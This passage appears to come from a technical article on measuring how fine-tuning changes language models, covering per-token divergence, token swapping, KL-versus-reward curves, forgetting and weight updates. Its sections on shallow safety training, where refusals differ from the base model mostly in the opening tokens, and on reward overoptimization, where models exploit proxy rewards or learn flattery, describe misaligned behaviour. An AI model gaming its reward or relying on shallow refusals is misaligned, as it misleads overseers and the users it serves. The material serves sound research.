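Here t is the position, and E is the average over text written by the tuned model. The corresponding sum of D(Qₜ ‖ Pₜ) on the starting model's text gives D(starting ‖ tuned). On text from any other source, the sum equals neither divergence, though the values at single positions can still be informative.

But the tuned model's text has the same limitation here as it did for Lin and colleagues' ranks, because it includes only contexts that this model produces. If the tuned model now refuses a request, the two models' predictions may differ only on the opening words of the refusal. To find out what the tuned model would do halfway through an answer it would never have started, researchers have to run both models on the text of such an answer.

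One check is to measure the change on text written by both the original and the fine-tuned model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) did this for models trained with reinforcement learning, using two responses to each problem in a mathematics test. The KL divergence was largest near the opening of the response and then fell sharply, whichever model had written the text. The opening also strongly affected accuracy. When the researchers made base models begin with a suitable cue, all four started reinforcement learning at a higher accuracy, and for Qwen3-14B the training then added little.

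A fixed set of answers is better for comparing several tuned models, because all of them are measured at the same positions. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) used 500 answers that a base model had written to harmful prompts. It also separated the effect of a token from the effect of its position by taking each token's average divergence and subtracting the average for the positions where that token appears. Without this correction, a word like "Sure" may show a high divergence only because it tends to come first, where divergence is high for all tokens.

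### What an average can hide

A mean JS of 0.005 over a 1,000-token answer can come from two very different changes. Training may have reversed the model's preference at ten positions, with a JS of 0.5 at each, and left the rest alone. Or it may have shifted every position slightly, by as much as a change from 50% to 60%. In the first case, the tuned model makes ten different choices, any of which may lead to a different solution. In the second, a model that always picks its most probable token may write the same answer as before. A histogram or a set of percentiles would distinguish the two cases.

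In practice, the change is often concentrated in a small share of tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) scored the tokens of mathematical text under a base model and under the same model after reinforcement learning, and measured how far each token's log-probability moved in either direction. Half of the total movement came from 5% of the tokens, and 70% came from 10%.

The affected tokens were mostly ones the model had been unsure about. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The higher-entropy half of the tokens accounted for 99.8% of the movement. This is partly because of how a language model turns its internal scores into probabilities. When a token has probability p, a small increase in its score raises p at a rate of p(1 − p). That rate is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%,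 so the same small change in score moves a 50% probability about 25 times as much as a 99% one. The measurement covered only mathematics, and the pattern may differ for agents that use tools over many turns.

Chat models' predictions also change more where the base model is uncertain. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, compared base and tuned versions of Llama-2, Gemma-2 and OLMo on mathematics, general knowledge and open-ended instructions. They grouped positions by the probability the base model gave its top choice. For Llama-2-70b on grade-school mathematics, the two versions disagreed more than 90% of the time where this probability was below 0.1. Positions with a probability below 0.5 made up only 11% of the text but included over 80% of the places where the tuned model's choice ranked below third in the base model's list. The base model alone can therefore give a fair idea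 of where tuning will change the output.

### Where reinforcement learning changes predictions

Meng and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of this kind. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. One version, SimpleRL, used GRPO, and the other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets each training step raise a token's probability further. They sampled 32 answers to each problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and measured JS on each tuned model's own answers.

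Divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions under SimpleRL and more than 83% under DAPO. Yet accuracy rose from about 8% to 25.5% with SimpleRL and to 44.8% with DAPO. Accuracy can therefore triple even when the mean divergence is close to zero. The comparison does not show that DAPO gained more because it changed more positions, since the two versions also had different training data.

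On average, the divergence was highest at the start of an answer, fell through the middle, and rose a little near the end. Meng and colleagues connect the start with choosing an overall approach and the end with formatting the result and stopping. In individual answers, large changes appeared at scattered points throughout. The token itself did not reliably indicate whether the divergence would be high. "The" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but the two models agreed at most of its occurrences.

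Even where the models differed most, the tuned model rarely chose a token that the base model had given a very low probability. At positions with a JS above 0.1, its top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in other pairs of models, where reinforcement learning reordered the top choices at only 1.0 to 4.1% of positions. The tokens it promoted had ranked about second in the base model on average.

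Meng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B by SFT on 42,000 examples of reasoning from a stronger model, which produced large divergences at many more positions than reinforcement learning did, spread over the entire answer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) likewise found a lower KL divergence after reinforcement learning than after SFT on several tasks. Some of this difference may come from the choice of text, since both papers measured each tuned model on its own answers. An SFT model writes in the style of its examples, and the base model may assign that style low probability even where the reasoning is familiar.

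Reinforcement learning does not always produce sparse changes either. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applied the JS threshold of 0.1 to several methods. Ordinary GRPO stayed close to the base model at most positions, but RLRT, a variant designed to explore more, changed far more of them. Tokens with a base probability below one in a thousand also became the top choice over ten times as often under RLRT as under the other methods. A share of changed positions that is typical of one method may therefore be suspiciously low for another.

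### Swapping tokens to see which changes matter

A large divergence shows that two models' predictions differ, but the difference may not be important. One model may be very likely to begin with "First" and the other with "To start", yet both may solve the problem. Meng and colleagues tested the importance of the changes directly by generating text with one model and replacing some of its tokens with the other's.

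In one direction, the base model writes the answer. At each position, a program computes the JS divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. If it exceeds a threshold, the tuned model supplies the next token and the base model continues from there. In the other direction, the tuned model writes the answer and the base model supplies the tokens where the divergence exceeds the threshold. The researchers could also stop the replacements after a set number and let the model writing the answer finish alone.

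| Test | Tuned model | Who writes | Tokens changed per answer | Share of answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% to above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Tuned | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% to below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% to above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Tuned | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% to below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% to above 14% |
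| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Tuned | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% to below 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% to above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Tuned | 181 | 9.9% | 32% to below 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, about 38 tokens from SimpleRL were enough to give the base model's answers the full benefit of training, and about 29 tokens from the base model were enough to remove it. These counts leave out positions where the second model chose the same token. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements grew, so the gain came from many token choices rather than one. Most of the base model's replacements looked reasonable to a human reader.

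Inserting the tuned model's tokens into the base model's output tests whether these choices are enough to produce the gain. The reverse swap tests whether the tuned model can keep the gain without them. The reverse test is slightly harder to interpret because it pushed accuracy below the base model's on AIME 2025, which suggests that mixing tokens from two models may itself do some harm.

The program ran the tuned model at every position to decide where to replace a token, and the tuned model generated each replacement from all the text so far. The 38 tokens therefore don't capture the whole effect of training, and a fixed list of 38 words would not produce the same result.

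The choice of positions matters. When Meng and colleagues placed DAPO's tokens at random positions, accuracy rose only slowly. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) ran a stricter comparison, in which a reasoning model corrected a base model's output. Replacing the roughly 4% of tokens where the two models disagreed most worked better than replacing 25% at random or replacing the first 25%. The latter result shows that a token is not important just because it comes early. The share needed varies between models. In a Llama pair, recovering 91% of the gap required replacing about 20% of tokens.

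Replacing a single token usually has a small effect on accuracy. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) found the first point in each mathematics answer where a tuned model and its base disagreed about content, forced one model's token or the other's, and let the tuned model finish. For one model, accuracy was 74.9% with the tuned model's token and 71.7% with the base's. For another, it was 80.9% and 78.4%. Because the tuned model finished the answer in both cases, it had a chance to recover from a worse token.

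Fei and colleagues turned the same idea into a practical method, in which a small tuned model supplies a word whenever a large base model's prediction is uncertain. Llama-2-70b solved 10.0% of grade-school mathematics problems alone and 46.2% with words supplied by the 7-billion-weight chat model, which solved 25.5% by itself. The tuned 70-billion-weight version solved 48.5%. With Llama-3, the combination did better than the large base model but often worse than the small tuned model alone. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Llama-3's post-training, which was meant to strengthen mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as style. When a base model writes most of the answer, the abilities it lacks can limit the result even if the tuned model supplies the key words.

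### The position profile of safety training

To study safety training, researchers often plot the average divergence against the position in the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues introduced this plot in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), using Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a third model, then computed the KL divergence between each safety-trained chat model and its base at every token of those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over the rest, where the two models made similar predictions.

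The opening words alone had a large effect. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the figure to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe in ordinary use even if training changed little beyond its first few predictions.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data produces this pattern. People who write example answers don't normally begin with a harmful answer and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no harmful continuations to correct. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also gives a mathematical reason. Late in an answer, the preceding text largely determines what comes next, so small changes to the weights have little effect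 on the prediction. A step of SFT or DPO from a base model therefore mainly changes predictions at early positions.

Later work uses the profile to check whether a new method changes predictions further into the answer. Sun and colleagues computed the mean KL at each position and found that it stayed high throughout the response on safety data. Their training rewarded models for assessing a request in their reasoning, keeping that reasoning free of harmful content, and reaching an answer consistent with it. The profile fits that aim but doesn't establish that the models became safer, because KL doesn't measure whether a change is an improvement. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers had also taught the models a fixed pattern of reasoning about safety, and the new wording alone could keep KL high. The separate test scores are stronger evidence. For the model with 7 billion weights,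 the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on general tasks fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. Averages at later positions also need some care, because they come only from answers long enough to reach those positions, which are fewer.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead measured how much training reduced the probability of the tokens in 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, a staged version of DPO suppressed these tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. This is more useful to a developer than KL because it shows that the later predictions moved away from the unsafe text.

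The shape of a profile also depends on the comparison model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before committing to a decision. Its divergence from an unaligned version that follows the same procedure was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision token, and then faded. The model differed sharply from the base model, which begins answering immediately, at the first token and stayed different. The comparison with the base model mixed the effect of the procedure with the effect of the safety training, which is a good reason to compare a tuned model with the model just before the intervention, even when an older base model is easier to obtain.

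### Too few places, or too small a shift at each

An update can be too small in two ways. It can shift the probabilities at the decisive positions by so little that the model still usually picks the same tokens. It can also change the predictions strongly at some of these positions but hardly at all at others that needed to change too.

Training settings can affect both how many positions change and how large the changes are. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO on the same data, changing only the limit on how far a step could raise a token's probability. The tighter limit produced changes at fewer positions, but the largest changes were bigger. The mean divergence alone would not show this difference. The number of training steps also matters. Over one DAPO run, the divergence grew fastest at the few positions where it was already largest, and the set of strongly changed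 positions came to resemble the final set mainly near the end. A run that stops early may therefore not have changed some positions that further training would have changed.

SimpleRL's results show that fine-tuning can work even when it changes few positions. Too little change is a problem when the goal score depends on positions that stayed the same. Developers can look for these positions by measuring the divergence separately for each kind of prompt and each part of the answer, especially where the tuned model still fails. If a better model for the same task is available, swapping its tokens into the tuned model's answers can show which changes would have helped.

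A larger update may be enough when the model's predictions shifted too little everywhere. It is less promising when the training data left out whole contexts, because making "I cannot" even more probable as an opening does little to change predictions in the middle of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues added the missing contexts by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 safety examples, placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal about half the time. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to preserve its other behavior. The divergence from the base model then rose substantially over the later tokens of harmful answers. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older system, as decided by a judge, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

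## Did the predictions move toward the goal?

KL and JS divergence measure how far a model's predictions moved, but not whether they moved the right way. Suppose the starting model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and only the first leads to a correct answer. One training run makes the model much better by changing the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, and another makes it much worse by changing them to 0.1 and 0.9. D(tuned ‖ starting) is 0.368 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) in both cases. Reversing the order of the models gives 0.511 nats in both cases, and JS is also the same for both runs.

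The change in the wanted token's log-probability does distinguish the two runs. It is log 0.9 − log 0.5 = +0.59 after the first run and log 0.1 − log 0.5 = −1.61 after the second.

### A signed measure of change

Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magnitude*, used this signed difference to study RLVR. (Their paper also appeared as *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*.) For a token y, they define

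Δlog p(y) = log P(y) − log Q(y)

where P is the tuned model's distribution and Q is the starting model's, both given the same preceding text. A value of +0.69 means that tuning doubled the token's probability, and −0.69 means that tuning halved it.

KL, written D(P ‖ Q), is the mean of these Δlog p values over tokens drawn from the tuned model. In the example, it is 0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × (−1.61) = 0.37. KL doesn't show whether the predictions moved toward the goal, because the tuned model mostly draws the tokens that tuning favored, whether or not those tokens are good.

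Huang and colleagues compared three RLVR-trained models with their base models: ORZ and DAPO, with 32 billion weights each, and UniReason, with 14 billion. Each model answered every AIME 2024 problem 32 times, and the researchers plotted histograms of several measures over the tokens. All the histograms peaked near zero because most predictions had hardly changed. The entropy and KL histograms looked nearly identical whether the tuned model or the base model had written the text. But the Δlog p histogram had a long positive tail on the tuned model's text and a long negative tail on the base model's.

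Some of this separation is guaranteed. If the text is sampled from the models' full distributions, the average Δlog p equals D(P ‖ Q) on the tuned model's text, which can't be negative, and −D(Q ‖ P) on the base model's text, which can't be positive. The two tails would therefore appear even if training had made the model worse. They help identify which model wrote a text, but we need a separate test to determine which model is better.

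### Which tokens carry the gain?

Huang and colleagues ran such a test using Meng and colleagues' token swapping. They had the base model write the text and compared several measures for choosing which tokens to replace. With KL or entropy, a program replaced tokens where the value was high. With Δlog p, it replaced a token if the value for that token was strongly negative, meaning that tuning had made the token less likely.

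With every measure, replacing between 5% and 30% of tokens could bring the base model up to the tuned model's accuracy. Δlog p required the fewest replacements, around 10%, followed by KL and then entropy. For example, ORZ scored 46.15% on AIME 2024, and its base model reached the same score with 10.8% of tokens replaced.

Δlog p has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it takes into account which token the base model sampled. In the two-token example, KL marks the position for replacement every time. After the first run, Δlog p marks it only when the base model picks the second token, which happens half the time. When the base model has already picked the favored token, replacing it usually gains little.

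The averages also don't show how much results differed between problems. On some problems, accuracy stayed at zero however many tokens the program replaced. On a few others, a small number of replacements lowered accuracy before further ones raised it. Huang and colleagues read some of these answers and found that the base model had failed to continue coherently after an unfamiliar token. A token that helps the tuned model may therefore be useless or harmful if the model writing the rest of the answer can't continue coherently from it.

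### Why rare tokens change most

Huang and colleagues traced the concentration of changes to the training gradient. When RLVR trains on a sampled token, it pushes on the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. If the token has probability p, the absolute sizes of these pushes add up to

2|w|(1 − p)

where w combines the answer's advantage with a correction for how far the model has changed since it sampled the answer. For the same w, a token with a probability of 0.01 produces a push 99 times as large as one with a probability of 0.99. In the training step that the researchers examined, low-probability tokens were rare but accounted for most of the total gradient. The tokens with the highest Δlog p after training also had low probabilities, in both the base and the tuned model.

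One experiment tested whether the rare tokens mattered by preventing Qwen2.5-Math-7B from sampling its least likely tokens during training. Even a mild filter, top-p sampling at 0.95, reduced the final accuracy substantially. Giving rare tokens extra weight during training instead raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 42.1% with ordinary DAPO to 43.8%, and from 44.3% to 46.8% for Qwen3-8B-Base.

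The reweighting result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rival method that gives extra weight to high-probability tokens also beat ordinary DAPO, reaching 43.1% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The rival method did worse when the model had 16 attempts at each problem, so the two methods differ more in how much variety they preserve than in average accuracy.

The formula explains where training makes large changes, but not whether they are improvements. The size of a change depends on how rare the token is, and its direction depends on the reward. A reward that favors flattery would promote rare flattering words just as strongly as a better reward would promote rare useful ones.

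### Going further in the same direction

If Δlog p points toward better answers, moving further along it should help. Huang and colleagues tested this without any more training by combining the two models' predictions as each answer was being written:

log P_γ(y) = log P(y) + γ Δlog p(y) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and γ sets how far to go beyond the tuned model. With γ = 0.1, the probability of the wanted token in the two-token example would rise from 0.90 to about 0.92 in the first run and fall from 0.10 to about 0.08 in the second. The second run would get worse because the formula amplifies mistakes as well as improvements.

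They applied this only where the sampled token had a strongly negative Δlog p, to avoid distorting the other predictions. With the base model writing and the extrapolated predictions supplying the replacements, the best results on AIME 2024 were:

| Model | Tuned model | With extrapolation | Settings that beat the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 52.6% | 55.4% | 9 of 10 |
| ORZ | 46.2% | 47.5% | 4 of 10 |
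| UniReason | 54.6% | 55.8% | 5 of 10 |

Each extrapolated score is the best of ten combinations of γ and threshold on the same 30 problems, so the gains are probably smaller than they look. The evidence is good for DAPO, where nearly every setting helped, but weak for the other two. Extrapolation also raised accuracy on Minerva, a test of 272 undergraduate science problems.

A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which some positive γ must help. It treats each whole answer as having its own adjustable score, and assumes that every training step raises or lowers that score in proportion to the answer's advantage. The total change then ranks the answers in the same order as their rewards, so a small further step raises the expected reward. Real models share their weights across all answers, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealization. Even where the theorem holds,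 it promises more of the training reward, which may not be the goal. (Extrapolating the weights is a related method, but changes the model itself.)

### Adding known good and bad answers

Δlog p measures how much more or less likely training made an answer. To find out whether that change was right, developers need either answers whose quality they already know or a test of outcomes.

When the answers are known, we can collect a good and a bad answer to each of several prompts not used in training, then sum Δlog p over each answer's tokens. Ideally, the total is positive for the good answers and negative for the bad ones. Both totals matter, not only the difference between them. Suppose the good answer's total is −5 and the bad answer's is −12. The good answer has gained relative to the bad one, which is all that DPO's loss requires, but it is about 150 times less likely than before. The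 lost probability has gone to answers in neither group, which could be better or worse than both.

In a fixed set of answers, the good and bad answers should be of similar length, because longer answers have more tokens over which differences can accumulate. A tuned model may also solve a problem in new words, which would lower the probability of the reference solution even though the model has improved. For tasks with many valid answers, it is safer to let the model write its own answers and score those.

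### How much gain should a given KL buy?

With a goal score, we can compare how much the score rose with how much the model changed. Dividing the gain by the KL makes larger changes look inefficient. In the two-token example, raising the wanted token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a KL of 0.020 nats, while raising it to 0.7 gives 0.082, about four times the KL for twice the gain. Small changes generally follow this pattern, so researchers usually plot the reward against √KL, where steady progress looks roughly like a straight line.

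A given KL also limits how much the score can rise. KL here means the divergence over whole answers, which is the sum over their tokens. If an answer is simply right or wrong, the smallest KL that can raise the success rate on a problem from q to p is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Going from 50% to 90% requires a KL of at least 0.368 nats, as in the two-token example, and going from 5% to 90% requires at least 2.4 nats. If the measured KL on such a problem is 0.1 nats, the model can't have made either improvement, whichever direction its predictions moved.

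Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a similar limit for graded rewards. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a KL of K nats, the average gain is then at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. The value of t that makes this limit tightest is √(2K)/σ, which gives

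gain ≤ σ√(2K)

The average reward can therefore rise by at most 0.2 standard deviations at a KL of 0.02 nats, and by at most 2 standard deviations at a KL of 2 nats.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

These limits are mathematical ideals. Developers can make a more practical comparison with best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n answers and a reward function picks the best. The weights stay the same, but selection changes the distribution of answers, and that change can be expressed as a KL from the model's ordinary distribution.

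The usual formula for this KL comes from ranking all possible answers from worst, at 0, to best, at 1. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n falls at position u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the KL between these two distributions is

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is an upper limit on the KL, although many papers had treated it as exact. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice among the n samples. If there are only two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. So the formula can greatly overstate the KL for multiple-choice questions but is much more accurate for essays.

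Best-of-n is a demanding standard for comparison. If rewards are normally distributed, picking the best of 16 answers by their true reward gains about 1.77 standard deviations, close to the limit of 1.92 at 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected answer beats an ordinary one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16.

Comparing a tuned model with the best of 16 answers, picked by the training reward, can help separate a bad reward from bad training. Suppose the tuned model's goal score hasn't improved. If picking the best of 16 does improve the goal score, the reward contains useful information that training failed to use. If picking this way raises the training reward but not the goal score, the reward itself is suspect.

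### When the true reward rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, established the curve of reward against KL divergence as a standard tool in 2022. A fixed reward model stood in for human judges, and its score was the true reward. A second reward model, trained on the first model's labels, gave the proxy reward. As optimization against the proxy continued, the true reward rose and then fell.

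Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the true reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets the later decline, and both depend on details such as the size of the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

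Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach its peak true reward and to decline from it, yet its peak was higher. A tuned model that gains less per nat than best-of-n may therefore be normal. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. Some changes increase KL without affecting either the true or the proxy reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the true reward against the proxy reward.

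Later work found the same rise and fall in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is consistent across alignment methods and model sizes, and that it can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete, so stopping after one pass does not reliably prevent it.

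No single KL value is safe for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of the Pythia language model with a method that rewards varied output. The model with 2.8 billion weights showed severe overoptimization at KL values similar to those that the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models reached without immediate collapse.

### More preference data supports a larger change

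Where the peak falls depends partly on how much the proxy reward model knows. Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. If K is much smaller than log M, the model could safely change more. If K is much larger, the extra change has no further information to draw on and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

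Because of the logarithm, adding data helps only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 takes 500 times as much data but only doubles log M, so it supports roughly twice the KL.

The researchers tested the data half of this formula with a 70-billion-weight reward model as the true judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. For each amount of data, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained 57.1%, so the results for that proxy don't distinguish the two logarithmic formulas. The square root fit better for the larger proxies. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they don't show whether the formula sets a good KL budget for actual training.

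### Reading the curve

A single tuned model gives one point. Checkpoints from the same run, or runs with different KL penalties, give a curve. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) used the second approach to compare a new reinforcement learning algorithm with PPO, a widely used one, and found that the two earned nearly the same reward at each KL. Combining the curve with the training reward narrows down the fault:

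| KL | Training reward | Goal score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Flat | Flat | Too little change, or no better answers to learn from |
| High | Flat | Flat | Drift unrelated to the reward, or a bug |
| High | Rising | Flat | A reward that misses the goal, or learning that doesn't carry over to new prompts |
| High | Rising | Rises, then falls | Overshoot against an imperfect reward |
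| High | Rising | Rising | A large but useful change |

When KL and gain are both low, how steeply the goal score rises with √KL matters more than the size of the gain. If the slope is about as steep as in earlier successful runs of the same method, a larger change is worth trying. A flat slope may mean that the direction is poor, or that the model's samples contain no better behavior to learn, as with Gan and colleagues' web agent. However, when the change is tiny, random variation can easily hide a real slope.

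When KL is high and gain is low, the training reward is the next thing to check. Lambert says practitioners treat a very large KL as a likely sign of a bug or a broken model. But there is no fixed threshold, and he also shows a healthy OLMo-2-7B run with no KL penalty, in which the reward climbs while the KL rises and then fluctuates.

When the goal score has peaked and fallen, an earlier checkpoint from the same run may be better than the final one. A KL penalty can have much the same effect as stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made the true reward level off sooner but didn't raise the true reward reached at any given KL divergence. They caution that this may depend on the training settings.

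Developers can compare runs at the same KL by adjusting the penalty automatically. Lambert describes an early method that changed the penalty by at most 2% per step, raising it when KL was above a target and lowering it when KL was below. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same KL, which made differences in their rewards easier to interpret.

Many 2026 recipes have dropped the KL penalty, including those for the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Lambert attributes this to automatic checks being much harder to exploit than reward models. In one recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version left it out. KL is still worth measuring without a penalty, since it may help detect problems with abilities that the reward doesn't cover.

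### Does KL predict damage to other abilities?

A model can reach its goal but lose other abilities, a loss researchers call forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied what determines how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated tasks such as coding and general knowledge. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less than models trained with SFT.

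To search for the cause, they built a toy task that took little enough compute to repeat many times. A small network first learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognize pictures of clothing. It then trained further on the digits alone, and the drop in its accuracy on clothing measured forgetting. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so there were many ways to get a perfect score.

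The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence D(starting ‖ tuned), measured on the new task. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation (R² = 0.96). The reverse, D(tuned ‖ starting), explained 93%. Several measures of weight change explained 34 to 58%, and changes in activations explained 52 to 55%. In the language models, KL explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

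One experiment supports the idea that KL does more than happen to correlate with forgetting. For the toy task, the researchers calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage came from ending up close to the original model, rather than from anything special about the algorithm. It tends to stay close because it samples answers from the model itself and reinforces the successful ones. Sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers makes every answer correct with the smallest possible change in KL.

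Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Retaining by Doing*, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, mainly because it trains on the model's own answers. But they found a weaker link between forgetting and KL, with a correlation of 0.52 across all their models, methods and tasks. That correlation means a straight line explains about 27% of the variation, compared with the 71% that a curve explained in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models.

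Pooling different tasks may account for some of the gap. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained by SFT on its own correct answers to general knowledge questions, had a KL of only 3.0 but lost 14 points on other tasks, while Llama-3.2-1B, trained with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, had a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing. Tasks with longer answers can have larger KL values for reasons unrelated to forgetting. In the detailed results for these two models, GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting on every task, but between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL sometimes forgot less. KL is therefore more useful for comparing runs on one task than as a general scale of damage, and small differences in KL are weak evidence of which run forgot more.

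There is also a more basic problem, which is that KL on the new task measures the change in the wrong place. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on forgetting that uses KL on the old task:

change in old-task reward ≤ B √(H·K̄/2)

Here B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and K̄ is the average KL per token on text that the old model writes for the old task. KL on the new task can stand in for K̄ only if the two tasks are similar. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on a series of recent, varied reasoning tasks and found that reinforcement learning caused serious forgetting. GRPO's usual KL penalty, which applies only to the new task, didn't prevent the forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn.

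The limit is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 500 tokens and an average KL of 0.001 per token, it allows the old-task score to change by as much as 0.5. A low KL on old tasks is reassuring, but developers still need to test the abilities they care about.

Other conditions also affect forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models forgot little when their training combined reinforcement learning, a large pretrained model and LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the weights. Removing any one of the three caused severe forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that forgetting also depends on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset and the learning rates of both pretraining and fine-tuning.

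The same paper suggests a way to measure and limit change on text like the old training data when that data is no longer available. The starting model can write sample texts, and training can include a penalty on the KL divergence between the starting and fine-tuned models on those texts. In a toy experiment, a small model learned four tasks in sequence, including addition and sorting, and mixing in self-written examples eliminated forgetting. In more realistic tests, the KL penalty led to the least forgetting, with either real or self-written text, and ordinary next-token training on the same texts did almost as well.

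## What does the difference in weights show?

Comparing predictions reveals only the changes that the prompts bring out. The update, Δθ, contains everything that training changed, and anyone who has both sets of weights can compute it by subtraction. But it is a list of billions of numbers, so researchers summarize it with a few measures, most of which don't show whether the model got better.

### Five measures of an update

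The relative norm, |Δθ|/|θ₀|, is the length of the update divided by the length of the starting weights. A value of 0.01 means training moved the weights by 1% of their starting length.

The share of weights changed is found by counting the weights that differ. Researchers often report the share that stayed the same instead, and call it sparsity. Neither share measures the Euclidean length of the update. Changing one weight by 10 gives an update as long as changing 100 weights by 1 each.

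The other measures need a little linear algebra. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, each of which turns one list of activations into another. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction, v, and produces output in one direction, u. A piece's strength is its singular value, σ, and the strongest pieces come first. The rank of a matrix is the number of pieces with a strength above zero. The u's and v's of the strongest pieces are the matrix's principal directions.

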